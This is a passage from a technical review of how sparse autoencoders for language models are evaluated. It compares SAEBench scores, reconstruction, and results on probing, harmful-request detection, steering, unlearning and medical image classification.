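These thresholds account only for noise in the test, not for the differences between SAEs that arise when the same design is retrained.

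### Do the scores improve with training?

Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, with an L0 of 50 or 100, and scored them at up to 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both probing scores, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score improved, but SCR and TPP with 500 deleted latents got worse in all four SAEs.

With fewer deletions, the results were mixed. TPP rose in all four SAEs when 10 latents were deleted but fell in all four when 50 were deleted. When 20 were deleted, SCR fell by about 0.07 per billion tokens in both BatchTopK SAEs but rose slightly in the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50.

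Chanin takes a score that falls during training to be measuring something other than quality, which assumes that training improves an SAE in every respect. Ordinary training rewards absorption, so a BatchTopK SAE might keep reconstructing better while its general latents fail to fire on more of the inputs they should. If so, SCR should fall during training, but less in a Matryoshka SAE.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) offers some support for this. It compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data, and the table shows its results for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80. A higher absorption score means less absorption.

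| Design | Training tokens | Absorption score | SCR, 20 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 0.899 | 0.330 |
| BatchTopK | 500 million | 0.750 | 0.261 |
| Matryoshka | 5 million | 0.925 | 0.399 |
| Matryoshka | 500 million | 0.980 | 0.433 |

But absorption can't explain every decline. On Pythia-160M, a Matryoshka SAE with 16,000 latents had less absorption when trained on more data, yet its SCR score fell from 0.136 to −0.187. In Chanin's experiment, SCR also fell in the Matryoshka SAEs once the test deleted 50 or more latents.

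He concludes that, by these scores, an untrained SAE would beat a trained one. The slopes don't show that, because they leave out the first 100 million tokens. In a separate check with 10 latents deleted, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both SCR and TPP. The trained SAE scored much higher on SCR.

### Do the scores track known features?

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial data comes from known features. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on it and built artificial versions of three tests:

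- The probing tasks ask whether a feature, or a combination such as "feature A or feature B", is present.
- TPP uses groups of four sibling features in place of professions.
- SCR trains a classifier on samples where two features always occur together, then deletes the latents for one of them.

He then compared each score's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by MCC, which measures how closely the latents' directions match the true features. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The probing row covers combinations that include features too rare to have their own latents.

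| Score | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing ($k$ = 1, 4, 16) | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 deleted) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 deleted) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing did best, but on single features with $k = 16$ it couldn't distinguish good SAEs from better ones, because almost all of them were over 99% accurate even though their MCC varied widely.

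SCR's ranking of SAEs reverses as more latents are deleted. With 500 deleted, SAEs with better features tend to score lower. Even with 10 deleted, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

This is probably because a perfect SAE has one latent for the unwanted feature, so when ten latents are deleted, the other nine deletions can only do harm. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents may need all ten deleted. The problem may be milder in a language model, where gender shows up in names, pronouns and much else, and deleting 20 latents is closer to what the task requires. In the artificial test, SCR's correlation with MCC was still positive at 20 deletions but had fallen to −0.31 at 50.

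TPP fails at every setting, though not always in the same way. With 10 deletions, it improves during training but has no relation to MCC. It also tracks MCC better on features that the SAEs were too narrow to represent (+0.42) than on features they should have learned. With 500 deletions, TPP tracks MCC but gets worse during training.

With 10 deletions, SCR's correlation was +0.90, +0.30 and −0.10 on three variants of the artificial data. Chanin treats this as a further sign of unreliability, but each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, so chance could explain much of the spread.

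This test can't cover RAVEL or automated interpretability because both need real text. Chanin didn't report the test's results for mean squared error either. Earlier results on the same data suggest that reconstruction would do poorly on it, since Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but had poor features.

### How well do the scores separate SAEs?

Chanin took the four SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens and divided the spread between their average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. A ratio of 1 means the differences between SAEs are no larger than the fluctuations.

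| Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 14.2 |
| Language model's loss | 8.4 |
| sae-probes | 5.4–6.6 |
| Original probing, $k = 1$ | 4.2 |
| SCR, 2–20 latents | 3.5–3.9 |
| RAVEL | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 1.1–1.6 |

No downstream score is nearly as reliable as mean squared error. But SCR with up to 20 latents is more reliable than RAVEL and automated interpretability, which the audit recommends keeping.

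A harder comparison used four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained three times. The versions differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step included. They ranked in the same order by mean squared error every time, but in no consistent order by SCR and TPP with 20 latents.

The version accounted for more than a fifth of the variance in only seven of 34 measures: mean squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity, the share of latents still alive, RAVEL, and sae-probes with one and five latents. It accounted for only 16% of the variance in the language model's loss. How steady the frontier is therefore depends on which measure of reconstruction is on the vertical axis.

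The noise helps explain why the average rank correlation between SAEBench's scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the Matryoshka versions. For the Matryoshka versions, scores on the original probing task with one latent had a correlation of −0.4 with scores on the same task with ten.

If a share $r$ of a score's variance reflects real differences between SAEs, the score's correlation with a perfect measure of usefulness can be at most about $\sqrt{r}$. For SCR with 10 latents, the SAE version accounted for 9% of the variance, so the correlation for a single score could reach only about 0.3. When SAEs are this similar, a weak correlation between the frontier and SCR would be almost no evidence about whether the frontier predicts usefulness.

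### Baselines with frozen random weights

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEBench's scores can tell a normal SAE from one whose training was deliberately restricted. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE:

- In a frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In a soft-frozen SAE, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
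- In a frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens. These are the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs. Each baseline uses the better of two random starting distributions.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, $k = 1$ | RAVEL |
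|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues' summary takes the best baseline for each score when it says that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL). The probing result comes from the frozen decoder and the RAVEL result from the soft-frozen decoder, and neither does well on both.

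Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs were significantly better than SAEs with frozen weights in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. They were better in all 30 on explained variance, so reconstruction was the more reliable way to detect frozen weights. That is partly because freezing weights directly limits how far training can reduce the loss.

The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as

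$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector at right angles to $r$. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every feature is almost at right angles to a random $r$, so a latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with any feature it needs. Korznikov and colleagues call such adjustments vanishingly small, but the direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. When they required a similarity of 0.95, which leaves room for only about 0.3 along a new direction, RAVEL fell to 0.681 and probing to 0.637.

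Changing nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 is close to no effect. On the other Gemma layer and on Llama, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline can match them there while having almost no effect.

The probing result is harder to dismiss. A classifier that uses one coordinate of the residual stream scores about 0.65 at this layer, so the frozen-decoder SAE, at 0.692, keeps more than half of the trained SAE's advantage over that baseline. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. But the frozen-decoder SAE has a trained encoder, and probing depends only on the encoder, so some of its latents may have learned to detect the concepts.

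A fully random SAE does worse. Chanin gave one the same L0 as a Gemma Scope SAE, and it scored 0.745 on sae-probes with five latents, compared with 0.881 for the trained SAE. This gap leaves more room for scores to differ between trained designs.

Another weakness of automated interpretability is that it gives every latent equal weight. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents contributing most to the activations were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. The ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on each input, but they barely affect an interpretability score averaged over 1,000 latents.

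### Similar scores from much less data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. The smaller amounts were enough for many scores. These results are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80.

| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Probing, $k = 1$ | SCR, 20 latents | RAVEL | Latents matching the 500-million-token SAE |
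|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.732 | 0.352 | 0.555 | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.366 | 0.540 | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.729 | 0.356 | 0.578 | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.765 | 0.354 | 0.573 | – |

A latent counts as a match if both its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same latent in the larger run. With 5 million tokens, almost no latents matched, yet SCR was practically unchanged.

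Loss recovered makes the SAEs look more alike than they are. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens failed to recover 2.1% of the loss, compared with 1.3% for the largest run, so its shortfall was about 60% greater.

The scores may be too crude to reflect the differences between the latents, or different dictionaries may be equally useful. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their latents. If that applies here, the SAE trained on 50 million tokens matches the 500-million-token SAE about as well as a second full training run would. The study doesn't include such a run, so the low match rates don't show that the SAEs trained on less data are worse.

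The paper's account of the training is also inconsistent. It describes the same number of training steps at every data budget, but also a fixed batch size and activations used only once. With a batch size of 2,048, 5 million tokens last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000. The smaller budgets may therefore have meant fewer training steps as well as less data.

Karvonen and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they scored SAEs during training. Many scores were close to their final values after 50 million tokens. They cautioned that a small improvement in score might still make a large qualitative difference.

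### Which differences count? A worked comparison

The same study includes a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE trained under nearly identical conditions, both with 16,000 latents, an L0 of 80 and 500 million training tokens. The thresholds below are 3.93 times the standard deviations that Chanin measured on a Gemma Scope SAE of the same width. The last column gives Matryoshka's lead when both designs were trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, as a rough check on how much the result varies between training runs.

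| Score | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Matryoshka's lead | Threshold | Lead with less data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.987 | 0.985 | −0.002 | – | 0, −0.001, −0.001 |
| Absorption | 0.907 | 0.993 | +0.086 | – | +0.001, +0.038, +0.032 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.821 | 0.849 | +0.028 | 0.012 | +0.030, +0.011, +0.016 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.354 | 0.459 | +0.105 | 0.043 | +0.052, +0.089, +0.104 |
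| TPP, 20 latents | 0.039 | 0.130 | +0.091 | 0.083 | +0.060, +0.061, +0.080 |
| Probing, $k = 1$ | 0.765 | 0.806 | +0.041 | 0.016 | +0.023, −0.044, +0.047 |
| RAVEL | 0.573 | 0.560 | −0.013 | 0.012 | +0.006, +0.009, −0.016 |
| Unlearning | 0.065 | 0.034 | −0.031 | – | −0.013, −0.095, +0.017 |

The difference is clearest on SCR, where it is more than twice the threshold and has the same sign at every data budget. The difference on automated interpretability is smaller but still large enough to count. The difference on TPP is barely above the threshold, but the three other comparisons are consistent with it.

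The probing difference is large enough to count if we consider only noise in the test, but BatchTopK won by 0.044 at 25 million tokens, so another pair of training runs might reverse the result. The RAVEL difference exceeds its threshold by only 0.001, and Matryoshka led at the two smallest data budgets but trailed at the two largest, so we should treat RAVEL as a tie. The unlearning scores vary too much to interpret.

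We have no threshold for absorption. The lead at 500 million tokens is probably real, because it is larger than the variation within either design and the nested loss was meant to produce it.

The two SAEs differ in loss recovered by only 0.002. The study's values for Gemma seem to move in steps of about 0.0016, probably because of low-precision arithmetic, so this difference is about one step. At this width and L0, the SAEs have nearly the same loss recovered, though their downstream scores differ clearly.

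### What remains of SAEBench's conclusion?

Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka best on absorption, probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL despite its worse reconstruction. Chanin recommends that nobody use SCR or TPP, two of those five measures. But his strongest evidence against SCR comes from deleting 50 or more latents. He treats 10 as the standard setting, while the main SAEBench results use 20, and Karvonen and colleagues describe similar trends from 5 to 50.

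The data-budget study trains new SAEs to repeat part of SAEBench's comparison, but it uses the same training library and tests. The table shows Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B for SAEs trained on 500 million tokens.

| Latents, L0 | Absorption | Probing, $k = 1$ | SCR, 20 latents | TPP, 20 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000, 80 | +0.086 | +0.041 | +0.105 | +0.091 | −0.013 |
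| 16,000, 160 | +0.003 | +0.081 | +0.114 | +0.117 | −0.009 |
| 65,000, 80 | +0.230 | +0.051 | +0.172 | +0.072 | +0.023 |
| 65,000, 160 | +0.063 | +0.032 | +0.150 | +0.091 | +0.005 |

Absorption is now the best evidence that the frontier can favour the wrong design. The differences between designs are often large, and the training objective explains them. However, the audit doesn't show that the score is reliable, and the test covers only first letters.

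Probing is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Matryoshka leads in all four rows, and probing tracked known features in the artificial test. But SAEBench's comparison used the original probing tasks, which are noisier than sae-probes and separate the designs poorly.

SCR is poor evidence that an SAE has found the language model's true features, since a perfect SAE can score lower than a flawed one. But it does measure how well deleting latents removes a classifier's bias. On Gemma-2-2B, deleting 20 latents from a Matryoshka SAE removes more of the bias than deleting 20 from a BatchTopK SAE, by a margin well above the noise. That difference matters to someone who wants to remove the bias, whatever the latents represent.

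TPP adds little evidence because its noise is large relative to the score and no setting passed both of the audit's validity checks. Matryoshka's win on RAVEL also looks doubtful, since BatchTopK led at the smaller width.

The reversal between Matryoshka and BatchTopK therefore holds, at least on Gemma-2-2B. It doesn't extend to Pythia-160M, where SAEBench found no SCR advantage for Matryoshka. In the newer study, both designs had negative SCR scores on Pythia at 500 million tokens, and Matryoshka led in only one of four settings.

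SAEBench also found that BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs had similar downstream scores. In the audit, most of these scores were too noisy to detect small differences in usefulness. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the designs' differences in reconstruction don't matter, and the frontier could be ranking the four correctly.

Settling that would take several training runs of each design and more precise tests. Chanin suggests using more datasets, as sae-probes does, and choosing latents for automated interpretability in a repeatable way. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their frozen baselines alongside any new design. This would require a lot of compute. In the audit, each of the 12 Matryoshka SAEs took about three hours to train on one GPU, and scoring the 16 language-model SAEs throughout training took another 500 to 650 GPU-hours.

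## Does either ranking predict success on tasks where simpler methods compete?

Neither the frontier nor SAEBench has reliably predicted success on tasks that can also be done without an SAE, for example with an ordinary classifier, a prompt or fine-tuning. However, few studies have tested either ranking directly. In most published comparisons, the simpler method did better. Most of these comparisons also used SAEs of a single design, so they are better evidence of whether SAEs are useful than of which SAE is most useful.

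### Classifying text under difficult conditions

An SAE loses some information, so Kantamneni and colleagues expected ordinary classifiers to win when training data is plentiful. But a classifier that can use only a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to go wrong, which might help when good training data is hard to get. They tested this on Gemma-2-9B with their 113 datasets, under four conditions:

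- **Scarce data.** The classifiers had between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance.** Positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- **Label noise.** The researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Covariate shift.** On eight tasks, the test data differed from the training data. For example, it was in another language, or it named cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

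The competing methods were logistic regression, PCA followed by regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all applied to the model's raw activations. For scarce and unbalanced data, the researchers imitated someone choosing among available methods by picking the one with the best validation AUC on each dataset and recording its test AUC. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE classifiers added, so the difference in test AUC is what the SAEs contribute. Validation scores are misleading when labels are wrong or the data shifts, so in those settings they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression.

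The SAEs did not improve performance on average. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE classifier scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUC fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, one scored best on up to 40 datasets, again with no meaningful gain in testing. Logistic regression did better on average than the SAE classifiers with noisy labels and with shifted data.

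One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the data shifted to French translations of those sentences. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary classifiers still used only the last token. When the researchers added one that could also use the whole text, the SAE classifiers' share fell to 8.7%.

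Before the main experiments, the researchers tested classifiers built on every Gemma Scope SAE available at layer 20. Denser SAEs did better, while width made almost no difference, so the researchers used the densest SAEs with 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. Reconstruction and probing therefore improved together as L0 rose, but the better reconstruction that usually comes with a wider dictionary did not improve probing.

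To compare designs, they took SAEs with 16,000 latents that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on Gemma-2-2B for SAEBench. These covered the seven SAEBench designs, with ReLU in an older and a newer version. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, and scores varied far more within each design than between designs. Subhash and Josh, the study's lead researchers, conclude in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that better reconstruction at a fixed sparsity doesn't seem to have improved probing in difficult conditions.

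Publication date is only a rough stand-in for position on the frontier, since Matryoshka is the newest of these designs but reconstructs worse than several older ones. Still, a large benefit to probing from better reconstruction or better SAEBench scores should have been visible, but neither ranking of the designs predicted success. SAEBench had found clear differences between the same designs on SCR and absorption, yet they didn't differ clearly in probing.

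### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues ran a similar test on one safety problem, detecting harmful user requests. They trained classifiers on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some wrapped the request in a jailbreak, text meant to get past a model's refusals. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with other jailbreaks. It also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

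A linear classifier on the raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on the shifted set. A classifier with a single latent couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the shifted set. The team had expected the opposite, because a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up misleading patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

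Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction had lost information the task needs. A linear classifier trained on the reconstruction instead of the raw activations scored 0.002 lower on prompts like those it was trained on and 0.048 lower on the shifted set. With an SAE trained further on chat data, the drop on the shifted set was 0.039. Better reconstruction might therefore help here, but an average such as explained variance could easily miss lost information that matters only on unusual prompts.

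Reconstruction can't be the whole explanation. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would give a poor sparse classifier. Or the SAE may represent misleading patterns just as well as genuine ones, so limiting the number of latents doesn't favour the genuine ones. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. They also didn't compare SAE designs, so although SAEs lost, the experiment doesn't show whether either ranking would have picked the best design.

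Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. They still considered the research valuable, but recommended much less work on the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction and more on understanding and fixing known faults. They cited Matryoshka's progress on absorption as encouraging.

### Finding faults in a dataset

Both teams had more success using SAEs to inspect their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless prompts in their training data contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded without detecting harm. They corrected the data before the main experiment, and the correction also helped the linear classifier that beat the SAEs.

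Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences and whose activations often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label for 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than a classifier with 128 latents, which was more accurate than logistic regression. The two trained classifiers probably did worse because they had partly learned the wrong labels.

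Simpler methods could find these faults too. Among the sentences labelled grammatical, those that logistic regression most confidently classified as ungrammatical were also mostly ungrammatical. In another dataset, a latent showed that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. Running the logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text pointed to the same difference, because the classifier responded most strongly to punctuation.

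Subhash and Josh say the SAEs made this work much easier, mainly because sites such as Neuronpedia already have tools for looking up what a latent responds to. Neither team tested whether SAEs with better reconstruction or better SAEBench scores reveal more faults.

### Steering a model's answers

To steer a model with an SAE, someone chooses a latent, such as one for baseball, and raises its activation while the model writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues built *AxBench* (2025) to compare this with other ways of getting a concept into a model's answers. The model responds to ordinary instructions, and a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads fluently ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean,

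$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

which counts as zero if any rating is zero. An answer that gets 1 for the concept and 2 for the rest scores 1.5.

The benchmark's main finding is its subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". The most effective method was prompting the model to include the concept. Prompting also outperformed LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.

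*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* used the same scoring to compare SAEs with one another. It trained 90 SAEs, each with 16,000 latents, across five designs, six sparsities and three language models. For each SAE, it sampled 100 latents with automatically written descriptions and measured how well each latent steered the model towards its description. It then compared each SAE's average steering score with that SAE's automated interpretability score from SAEBench.

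Kendall's tau between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better. The relationship was strongest in sparse SAEs and disappeared in dense ones.

| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau, interpretability and steering | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

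Only the value at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. Each value comes from 15 SAEs across three language models, so differences between those models could explain some of the pattern.

The next table shows how the designs compared. The steering scores are averages over the six sparsities, and tau again compares interpretability with steering.

| Design | Steering, Gemma-2-2B | Steering, Qwen-2.5-3B | Steering, Gemma-2-9B | Average | Tau |
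|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.142 | 0.192 | 0.174 | 0.169 | 0.39 |
| BatchTopK | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.161 | 0.163 | 0.32 |
| ReLU | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.140 | 0.155 | 0.36 |
| JumpReLU | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.113 | 0.133 | 0.42 |
| Gated | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.124 | −0.20 |

The researchers also tested whether reconstruction predicts steering. Tau was −0.24 for loss recovered and −0.20 for explained variance, so SAEs that reconstructed better tended to steer slightly worse. The researchers take this as evidence that training for reconstruction doesn't produce latents that steer well. But they calculated both figures over all 90 SAEs, with L0 ranging from 50 to 820, so the negative values may only mean that denser SAEs steer worse, and they don't show how an SAE's position on the frontier relates to steering.

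SAEBench ranked the same five designs by loss recovered, and we can roughly compare that order with the order of their steering averages. The two orders agree on seven of ten pairs, and TopK and BatchTopK lead both. ReLU is last in the SAEBench order but steers better than JumpReLU and Gated on all three language models. This is weak evidence that the frontier has some value for predicting steering, because the SAEBench order comes from different SAEs and the steering differences are tiny on a scale that runs to 2.

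### Choosing better latents

The low steering scores may come from poor choices of latent rather than poor dictionaries. Many latents respond to a concept without much affecting what the model writes. For example, one latent in the 90-SAE study had a perfect interpretability score as a detector of the symbol for pi but a steering score of zero. Another had a vague description and an interpretability score of 0.57, but a steering score of 1.32.

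Arad and colleagues proposed choosing latents by an output score. It measures whether amplifying a latent makes the model more likely to produce the words that the latent's direction favours. The 90-SAE study introduced a simpler measure, based on the model's most likely next token after a neutral phrase:

$$\Delta C = \log p_{\text{base}} - \log p_{\text{amp}} .$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of the most likely token in the normal model, and $p_{\text{amp}}$ is the probability of the most likely token after amplifying the latent. If amplifying a latent lowers the top probability from 0.4 to 0.1, $\Delta C$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A value far from zero, whether positive or negative, means the latent strongly affects the model's predictions.

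| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by $\Delta C$ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting latents by either method mattered more than the choice of design. Selection raised the scores by 71% to 147%, while the best design's average was 37% above the worst design's. The paper reports that $\Delta C$ improves on the output score by 52.52%, but that figure is the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the random sample. The scores in the table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. Some of this improvement may be luck, because the researchers tried several sets of high-scoring latents for each SAE and kept the set that steered best.

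After selection by $\Delta C$, the tau between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. Choosing the most interpretable tenth of the latents lowered steering scores by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but raised them by 10% on Qwen. SAEBench's interpretability score therefore predicted steering weakly when latents were chosen at random, and had no detectable relationship with it when they were selected by $\Delta C$. The study didn't compare steering with SAEBench's other downstream scores.

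Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied to AxBench by improving the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, instead of asking a language model to describe each latent. They looked for latents that fire often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, removed those with a low output score, and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all.

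With these changes, Gemma Scope SAEs came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting is a somewhat unfair competitor, since developers trained the model to follow instructions. Still, someone who only wants the concept in the answer would use a prompt. The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs, because keeping only the best matches leaves out concepts that the SAE represents badly.

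The matched latents steered surprisingly well even when Jørgensen and Hansen chose them without the output score. A good match to human labels may therefore predict steering better than SAEBench's interpretability score. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that both high-L0 and low-L0 SAEs could steer, so the advantage of sparse SAEs in the 90-SAE study may depend on how researchers choose and label the latents.

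Another steering task is to make a model answer in a chosen language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report results from CLaS-Bench, a benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues that scores both the language and the relevance of the answers. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a simple method takes the average difference between activations for two languages and adds it to the model's activations. It scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the same calculation on an SAE's latents. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

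### Removing knowledge from a model

In an early comparison on unlearning, SAEs were also less effective than methods without an SAE at removing knowledge of bioweapons, according to Kantamneni and colleagues. The SAE procedure came from Farrell and colleagues in 2024, and SAEBench later adapted it. In SAEBench's version, ReLU SAEs did about as well as designs with much better reconstruction.

Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested the effect of width. They taught four language models facts about invented authors, then tried to make each model forget one author and remember the others. For every layer, they trained ReLU SAEs with 4,000 to 64,000 latents. They suppressed the latents that fired more strongly on the author to be forgotten than on the rest, and measured

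$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{increase in loss on the forgotten author}}{\text{increase in loss on the other authors}} .$$

A selectivity of 1 means the intervention damages both equally. The score doesn't measure how much the model forgot, since increases of 0.6 and 0.1 give the same ratio as increases of 0.006 and 0.001.

| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
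|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Wider dictionaries helped in the two largest models and slightly hurt in the smallest. SCR scores, by contrast, got worse with width for most designs in SAEBench.

Hatua and colleagues attribute the gain to better separation, meaning that fewer latents are active for both the forgotten author and the others. In Llama, the shared portion of active latents fell from 94% to 34% as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 16,000 latents. It hardly changed between 16,000 and 64,000 latents, but selectivity kept rising, so separation can explain only part of the improvement.

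Reconstruction error might explain some of the rest. The loss before the intervention comes from the unaltered model, but the loss afterwards comes from the model running on the SAE's reconstruction. Any reconstruction error therefore raises the loss on all the authors. Suppose suppressing the latents adds 0.5 to the loss on the forgotten author and 0.1 to the loss on the others, for a selectivity of 5. If reconstruction error adds another 1.0 to both, the selectivity falls to $1.5/1.1$, or about 1.36. This could explain the very low score of the narrowest SAEs on GPT-2 Large.

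If so, an SAE that reconstructs better would also score better on this test, at least when the improvement comes from a wider dictionary. But the main results don't include reconstruction scores, and the researchers used the same training settings at every width, so L0 may have changed too. They also didn't test other SAE designs or methods without an SAE. The study gives some reason to prefer wide dictionaries for unlearning in the larger models, but it doesn't establish that either ranking predicts success.

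### Classifying medical images

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, found a case where better reconstruction went with worse classification. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on the outputs of BiomedParse, a medical image model, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one, for 909,873 CT and MRI images. They then trained classifiers to recognise anatomy from the SAEs' latents.

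| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | BiomedParse with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| AUC without an SAE | 0.907 | 0.912 | – |
| Share of that AUC kept by the best SAE | 90.2% | 93.0% | – |
| Share kept with only ten latents | 87.8% | 82.4% | – |

The shares correspond to AUCs of about 0.82 for BiomedParse and 0.85 for DINOv3. DINOv3 had the better classifier, although its SAEs explained much less variance. With only ten latents, BiomedParse did better, with an AUC of about 0.80 to DINOv3's 0.75. In both cases, the simpler method of classifying directly from the image models' outputs did better than any classifier that used latents.

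This comparison is between image models, not SAE designs. Explained variance depends partly on how easy a model's outputs are to compress, and easily compressed outputs don't necessarily contain more information about anatomy. In an extreme example, the SAEs for a version of BiomedParse with random weights explained up to 91.5% of the variance, but their classifiers reached an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. This is a reason not to compare reconstruction scores across models, but it doesn't contradict using the frontier to compare designs on the same model.

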